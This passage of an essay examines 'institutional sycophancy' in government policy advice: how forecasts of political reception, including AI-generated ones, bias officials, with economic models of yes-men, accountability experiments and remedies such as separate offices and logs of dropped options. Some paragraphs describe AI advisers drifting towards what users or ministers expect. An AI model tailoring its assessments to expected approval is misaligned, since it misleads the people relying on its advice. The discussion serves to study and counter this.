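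If researchers used 50 sets and treated the two conditions as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 32 points, so the result could easily be chance. With 400 sets, the interval would narrow to between 9 and 21 points. Researchers should also repeat the question without a forecast, to see how often the ranking changes by itself, and add an irrelevant paragraph of the same length to some prompts, to check whether extra text alone affects the ranking. Other prompts should include a forecast that the experts' choice will be popular. If this raised the figure above 80%, that would be good evidence that the model was favouring popular options.

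The forecast would have to leave out anything relevant to the policy's merit, such as whether drivers would obey a speed limit. Even a bare forecast that 60% of MPs will vote against the limit could be evidence about its merit if the MPs know something the model doesn't. To rule that out, researchers could tell the model that the MPs had seen the same evidence and objected only because they feared losing votes.

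Even if a model passed this test, its forecast might still sway the decision, because the official reads it too. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which brief summaries of group opinion, without arguments, changed how strongly people held their moral judgements. Researchers could test for a similar effect by giving civil servants the same sets of options and showing the forecasts to a random half of the group. If the model's ranking stayed the same but the two halves ranked the options differently, the spillover would come from the readers, and retraining the model would not remove it.

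## Institutional sycophancy and ways to keep the two assessments apart

A forecast that sways each official only slightly can still change a department's advice a great deal, because several people handle the advice before it reaches the minister. An analyst lists the options, a team leader shortens the list, a director rewrites the summary, and the minister's private office decides what the minister will read. The phrase "institutional sycophancy" has no settled definition. Here it means that an organisation's advice shifts towards what people expect will be approved as it passes from one level to the next.

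Institutional sycophancy can distort advice without anyone choosing an option they believe is worse, as happens in pandering. Suppose an analyst estimates that a 20mph limit would prevent 12 injuries a year. The team leader, who expects the minister to dislike the idea, changes this to "up to 12", and the director changes it to "some reduction in injuries". The minister reads the summary and sincerely concludes that an advertising campaign would do just as well. Nobody has lied and the minister hasn't pandered, but the summary omits the figure that might have changed the decision.

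Loyal service to an elected minister is different from sycophancy. A minister who promised not to lower speed limits can tell officials to work on speed cameras instead, and they should do so. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on comparing options for public spending, gives officials a duty to provide "objective, honest and impartial advice" and leaves the objectives and the decision to others. An official can be loyal and honest by telling the minister that a lower speed limit would prevent the most injuries and would also anger half the party. The advice becomes sycophantic when the official plays down the safety benefit because of the expected anger.

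### Why subordinates echo the boss

Managers often can't check a subordinate's work against the facts, so they check it against their own opinion. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that this gives subordinates a reason to agree with the boss. The problem arises because the organisation wants people to work hard and has no better way to tell whether they have.

The blog post *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, explains the model with three numbers. X is the number of injuries a speed limit would prevent, S is the analyst's estimate after studying the evidence, and B is the director's rougher estimate. If nobody will learn X, the director can judge the analyst only by how close S is to B. This works as long as the analyst doesn't know B. If the director's errors are as likely to be too high as too low, the analyst's best guess at B is also their best guess at X, and they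 can improve it by studying the evidence.

But if the evidence points to 12 and the analyst overhears the director say "about five", the analyst will get the best appraisal by reporting five. A director who doesn't realise this will take the report as confirmation and feel surer, although neither of them has learned anything about speed limits.

A reception forecast could work like the overheard remark. In a department that promotes people whose advice ministers like, a tool that predicts what ministers or their MPs will like is an easy way to estimate B. Prendergast's paper is about firms and long predates such tools, so this is an inference from the model, but a fairly direct one.

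Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay, even though it loses some effort, because employees are more honest when their pay doesn't depend on the boss's opinion. Civil servants' pay usually depends little on any single piece of advice, but their promotion may depend on what superiors think of them.

Overcoming Bias points out that a boss who wanted honest estimates would hide B until the analyst had finished, yet bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions known, which doesn't fit the model. Perhaps the boss is a director who reports to a minister, and the minister would take disagreement within the team as a sign of incompetence. The director would then want the analyst to know B so that their figures match when they reach the minister. This is speculative, but it would explain why people feel pressure to agree at every level.

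Block (2001), in a comment on Prendergast's article, argues that the real yes-man problem is in government, because a firm full of yes-men loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while a ministry full of them survives. That is plausible for policies whose results nobody measures, but less convincing for services such as hospitals, where patients and inspectors soon notice failures.

Advisers who want almost exactly what the minister wants can also slant a recommendation, to avoid a refusal rather than to win praise. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more about the available projects and shares the decision-maker's preferences, except that the adviser ignores what the decision-maker could gain by rejecting them all. Suppose a minister could spend the road-safety budget on hospitals instead. An official who badly wants some road-safety project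 to go ahead may recommend cameras, which are easy to defend, over redesigned junctions, which both would prefer if the minister knew the facts.

Uneven checking makes this worse. Cheng and Reshidi, whose model showed how an AI adviser's answers can drift towards what the user expects, note that a user who is blamed only for mistaken departures from the status quo can rationally check mainly the surprising answers. Many managers are in that position. A director who approves a new speed limit will be blamed if it fails, but few people ask who decided to keep the old one. An analyst whose unwelcome findings go through three extra reviews has a reason to produce welcome ones. In the model, checking all answers at the same rate removes that reason but encourages exaggeration. More frequent checks reduce the exaggeration but don't eliminate it.

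### Bad advice that usually turns out well

An adviser can support a harmful proposal just because they want to be right. In *Rational sycophants and catastrophic risks* (2026), the game theorists Robert Axelrod and Scott Page describe an adviser who expects an action to do harm but still backs it, even though the leader rewards good advice and punishes bad advice equally.

Suppose a minister is thinking of postponing repairs to a dam. There is a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong and the country gains 1 unit, and a 10% chance that the dam fails and the country loses 20. The average result is

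(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −20) = −1.1

so the minister should repair the dam. But suppose the adviser gains one point for advice that turns out right and loses one for advice that turns out wrong. Supporting the delay earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points, and opposing it costs an average of 0.8. The adviser who wants a good record should support the delay.

Axelrod and Page show that this can happen when an action has a positive median, meaning that it usually turns out well, but a negative mean, because the rare failures are so bad. The leader will also find it hard to detect. If the minister takes five such gambles, there is a 59% chance that all five succeed. The adviser who supported them then has a perfect record, and the adviser who rightly opposed them appears to have been wrong five times.

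*Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026), from Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, reports that Axelrod and Page's study cites the Challenger disaster, the Vietnam War and General Motors' decision to keep a flawed ignition switch. They say that support for these decisions may have been rational given the advisers' incentives. The cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since a fair test would also need risky decisions that turned out well.

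A forecast of the typical reaction could hide a rare disaster in the same way, although no study seems to have tested this. Most people would probably welcome the money saved on the dam, and a synthetic poll would report that approval but not what they would say after a flood. Even a tool that looked further ahead would miss the danger if it reported only the most likely reaction, which is mild approval in nine cases out of ten. An official should therefore also ask for the worst plausible reaction and what would cause it.

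Axelrod and Page recommend judging advisers by the depth and coherence of their reasoning rather than by results, and requiring every decision to include worst-case scenarios. They concede that leaders will find it hard not to reward advice that worked. *Science and policy in extremis*, on the UK's first response to COVID-19, proposes that scientific advisers describe the scenarios in which following their advice would lead to serious regret. It also warns against planning only for the worst case, because a policy that suits that case may do badly in a milder one.

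### How small filters add up

Some filtering is necessary, because no minister can read about every option. But a small tendency to drop unpopular options adds up when advice passes through several levels. Suppose the best option must get past four people, and each has a 20% chance of dropping it for fear of how others will receive it. If their decisions are independent, the option has a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of reaching the minister.

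| Chance that each level drops the best option | Chance that it survives four levels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 30% | 24% |

If there is a 20% chance of the best option being dropped at each level, all four people can truthfully say they forward it four times out of five. None of them sees the combined effect, and the minister doesn't either, because the options that arrive all look reasonable.

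The calculation exaggerates the loss if everyone drops options for the same reason. In the extreme case, any option the first person keeps is also kept by the other three, and the best option survives 80% of the time. A shared AI forecast could therefore help within a single chain of command if people relied on it instead of adding their own fears. If they kept those fears and the forecast became a fifth filter with the same 20% chance of removing the best option, that option's chance of surviving would fall to 33%.

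Sharing a forecast is more clearly harmful between teams. Suppose five teams in different departments consider the same good idea, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly dropping it. If they judge independently, the chance that all five drop it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all follow the same forecast, the chance is 1 in 5. Having people who make different mistakes partly protects an organisation, and it loses that protection if they all ask the same model. Adding a second model may not restore it. In the synthetic poll by Morris and colleagues, adding another company's model barely changed the errors.

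There is little direct evidence on how this works in real institutions. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* points out that a chatbot summarising a policy area for an official also determines what the summary leaves out. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), an essay in an Indian military journal, argues that AI can filter out the unexpected across a whole armed force by failing to prioritise it. Both are arguments about what could happen. Kwik (2025), also writing about military AI in *Digital Yes-Men*, thinks developers can never completely remove sycophancy from a model, and so recommends user training and organisational procedures too.

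### Judging merit before seeing a forecast

The simplest procedure is for officials to rank the options on merit, in writing, before they see any forecast of approval. The best evidence for it comes from psychology experiments on accountability, which here means expecting to justify one's opinions to somebody. A systematic review of this literature by Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) included 266 experiments.

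Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the earlier part of this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. People who know their audience's views tend to drift towards them, while people who don't know them think more self-critically. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) had shown both effects in one experiment, reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants expected their answers to stay anonymous. The others expected to defend their opinions to another participant. Some of them were told this person was liberal, some were told the person was conservative, and some were told nothing about the person's views.

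Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating an opinion, and the other half afterwards. The researchers scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who gave only one side of the argument scored 1, and someone who recognised both sides without connecting them scored 3. The opinions in the table come from the participants who wrote their thoughts first.

| Expected audience | Opinion (1 to 7, higher is more liberal) | Complexity of thoughts written before stating an opinion | Complexity of thoughts written afterwards |
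|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who knew their audience's views shifted towards them, and people who didn't know them thought in the most complex way. The shift went beyond politeness. It appeared only among participants who had time to think first, and it shrank when the researchers controlled for the private thoughts participants had written down. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that participants had tried to see the issue as their audience would and had partly persuaded themselves. Officials who read a forecast that an option will be unpopular before they assess its merit may therefore sincerely come to think less of it.

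The last column shows that participants who had already stated an opinion they would have to defend gave simpler, more one-sided reasons for it. Analysts who have to sign a final ranking before they see the forecast may likewise defend it even against a good objection. It would be better for the department to treat the first ranking as provisional and let analysts change it if they record the new fact about the policy's effects that changed their minds, such as poor compliance on rural roads.

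These effects may not carry over to government. The complexity scores differ by only half a point on a seven-point scale, and complex thoughts are not always correct. Professionals may also respond differently. In *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999), advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting, and accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to their own constituencies over the most accurate information. In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, an interview by Beck (2017), Philip Tetlock said most forms of accountability don't improve judgement, and that there is a "big gap" between the laboratory and the world.

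The main practical difficulty is that civil servants usually know what their minister thinks. To reduce the influence of this knowledge, a department could tell analysts that a reviewer from elsewhere, chosen at random after they finish, will question their reasoning. It can also withhold the approval forecast until they have written a page on each option. The analysts will still need some predictions of behaviour, such as how many drivers would obey a speed limit, so someone has to separate those from predictions of approval. They will also spend time on options that could never pass, though writing only a page on each keeps that time short.

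### Separate offices

A government can give the two assessments to different organisations. The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to estimate what bills would cost. Its analysts work for Congress as a whole, publish their estimates and don't recommend policies, so a committee chair who dislikes a figure can't quietly rewrite it.

The office's experience with health care in 2017 shows that a separate office can make sure an estimate is produced but can't make legislators wait for it. In March the office estimated that a Republican bill to replace much of the Affordable Care Act would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. Party leaders badly wanted the bill, and many would surely have preferred a lower number. The House passed an amended version in May without waiting for a new estimate, which came three weeks later and put the figure at 23 million.

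The CBO also assesses only part of a policy's merit, mainly its effect on the budget. Legislators can design a bill to get a good estimate, for example by moving costs outside the period the estimate covers. This is also a form of pandering, although to an audience that cares about costs.

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers discuss how independent intelligence analysts should be from politicians. They cite evidence that more independent central banks manage the trade-off between inflation and unemployment better, which suggests that independence can improve decisions. But most departments have many vague aims rather than a few measurable ones like a central bank's. Tetlock and Mellers also warn that analysts who answer only to each other might start writing only for each other.

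### Formal appraisal

Britain's Green Book sets out a procedure for departments that is meant to protect merit assessments. Officials first state what the policy should achieve, then draw up a longlist of options, cut it to a shortlist, and estimate the costs, benefits and risks of each shortlisted option. They must also correct for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. The Green Book's typical criteria for cutting the longlist include meeting the objectives, benefiting society and being affordable. They don't include popularity, although a department could add it.

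The guidance also asks officials to calculate switching values, which show how far an assumption would have to change before an option stopped being worth the money. They could do the same for a reception forecast. In the earlier example with three options, A overtook B once A's chance of passing exceeded 42%. A minister who sees that threshold beside a forecast of 30% can ask whether the forecast might be 12 points too low.

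Formal appraisal is slow. According to The MJ, a local government magazine, a 2024 review found that business cases for research and development averaged about 250 pages and took nine months to get approval. A reception forecast takes minutes, so it will often be the only evidence available when officials first narrow down their ideas. The Treasury has responded by making its appraisal guidance, the Green Book, more than 40% shorter, according to its report *Green Book Review 2025: One year on* (2026).

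A thorough procedure can also give the wrong kind of evidence too much weight. The Treasury found that decision-makers had relied too heavily on benefit-cost ratios, which leave out effects that can't be priced. Its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) noted that business cases typically address how best to carry out a project rather than which project would be right for an area. If the speed limit has already been dropped for fear of its reception, even a flawless appraisal may only identify the cheapest way to run the advertising campaign.

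### Organised disagreement

A department can also make sure someone argues for the options others would drop. The political scientist Alexander George proposed this for American presidents in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). Advisers with opposing views would argue in front of the president, who would hear the best case for each option before choosing.

George recognised that a debate is worth little if one side has all the staff and information, or if there is no time to hold it. He therefore wanted a neutral official to oversee the process, strengthen weak advocates and find someone to argue for any option that nobody was defending. That official could not also promote a policy of their own. George argued mainly from the history of foreign policy decisions, so the evidence that his system produces better decisions is suggestive at best. The system also takes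 up senior people's time, and a department that loses the argument may leak its case to the press.

Dissent can also be dishonest. Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* presents a model in which some subordinates defy the boss to look talented. When subordinates know how good their information is and the boss does not, disobeying suggests that it is very good. A minister who starts to reward disagreement may therefore get more of it without getting better advice.

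AI could make George's system easier to run. Pradhan and colleagues found that models can generate arguments for either side of a question, so an official could use one to produce the strongest case for each dropped option. But a model has no job at stake and no staff who know the subject, and a minister can end the session when its argument becomes inconvenient. A human advocate would still have to check and defend the arguments it supplies.

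### Keeping a record

All these procedures are easier to evade if nobody knows which options officials dropped. A department could keep a log of every option it seriously considered, recording the forecast, the option's merit ranking before and after it, and the reason for any change. The minister's papers could include one line on each option that officials left out. This would take little work, and it would let the minister ask about an option dropped at any of the four levels.

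Current publication rules don't reach that far. The Treasury says departments are now consistently publishing business cases for major projects for the first time. *Publishing business cases guidance for departments* requires them to include the complete shortlist, with costs, benefits, risks and the reason for the final choice. That lets outsiders see whether the chosen option was the best on the shortlist. But the guidance doesn't list the longlist among the minimum contents, and an idea dropped in the first week may not even have reached the longlist.

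A log would also allow an audit. Suppose a department drops 200 options in a year, and independent analysts fully assess 20 of them, chosen at random. If three are better on merit than the option the department chose instead, the best estimate is that 30 of the 200 were. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 70, but even 10 would be worth knowing about.

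Publishing the forecasts themselves is riskier. MPs who read a forecast that they will rebel might use it to bargain for concessions, and a minister might avoid asking for a forecast that could later prove embarrassing. Germany's cabinet kept its opinion research secret until a politician sued, which suggests that governments are reluctant to publish this kind of material. A published warning may also look wrong because the department acted on it, which Tetlock and Mellers call a self-negating prophecy. Publishing after the decision, perhaps a year later, would avoid the bargaining and still let outsiders check the forecasts.

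Officials may manipulate whatever the record measures. Tetlock and Mellers recall that managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who got bonuses only if earnings rose each year, changed the timing of shipments to produce those increases. Forecasters scored on accuracy could pad their record with easy predictions, and analysts scored on procedure could hide careless work behind tidy forms. Tetlock and Mellers favour considering some mixture of accuracy and procedure scores, since each can expose cheating on the other.

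### Advice that nobody uses

The main objection to keeping merit and reception apart is that ministers will ignore advice that takes no account of politics. A minister with a slim majority and a vote on Thursday has little use for a careful paper on a road safety policy that 40 backbenchers have vowed to vote against. If analysts keep producing such papers, the minister will turn to special advisers, who understand the politics but may know much less about road safety, and merit will have even less influence than before.

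Tetlock and Mellers think that making analysts completely subordinate to politicians encourages sycophancy, but that policymakers have legitimate and often urgent needs and should have some power to make analysts meet them. The right balance depends on whether one worries more about pushy politicians or about analysts who pursue their own agenda.

The objection is strong against keeping the two assessments permanently separate, but weaker against delaying the forecast. Analysts can judge the speed limit's effects on Monday and read the forecast of its political reception on Tuesday, in time to suggest an exemption for rural roads or a trial in three willing towns. In an emergency, even a day may be too long, and the analyst may only have time to give the minister one sentence on what would work and a separate one on what would pass.
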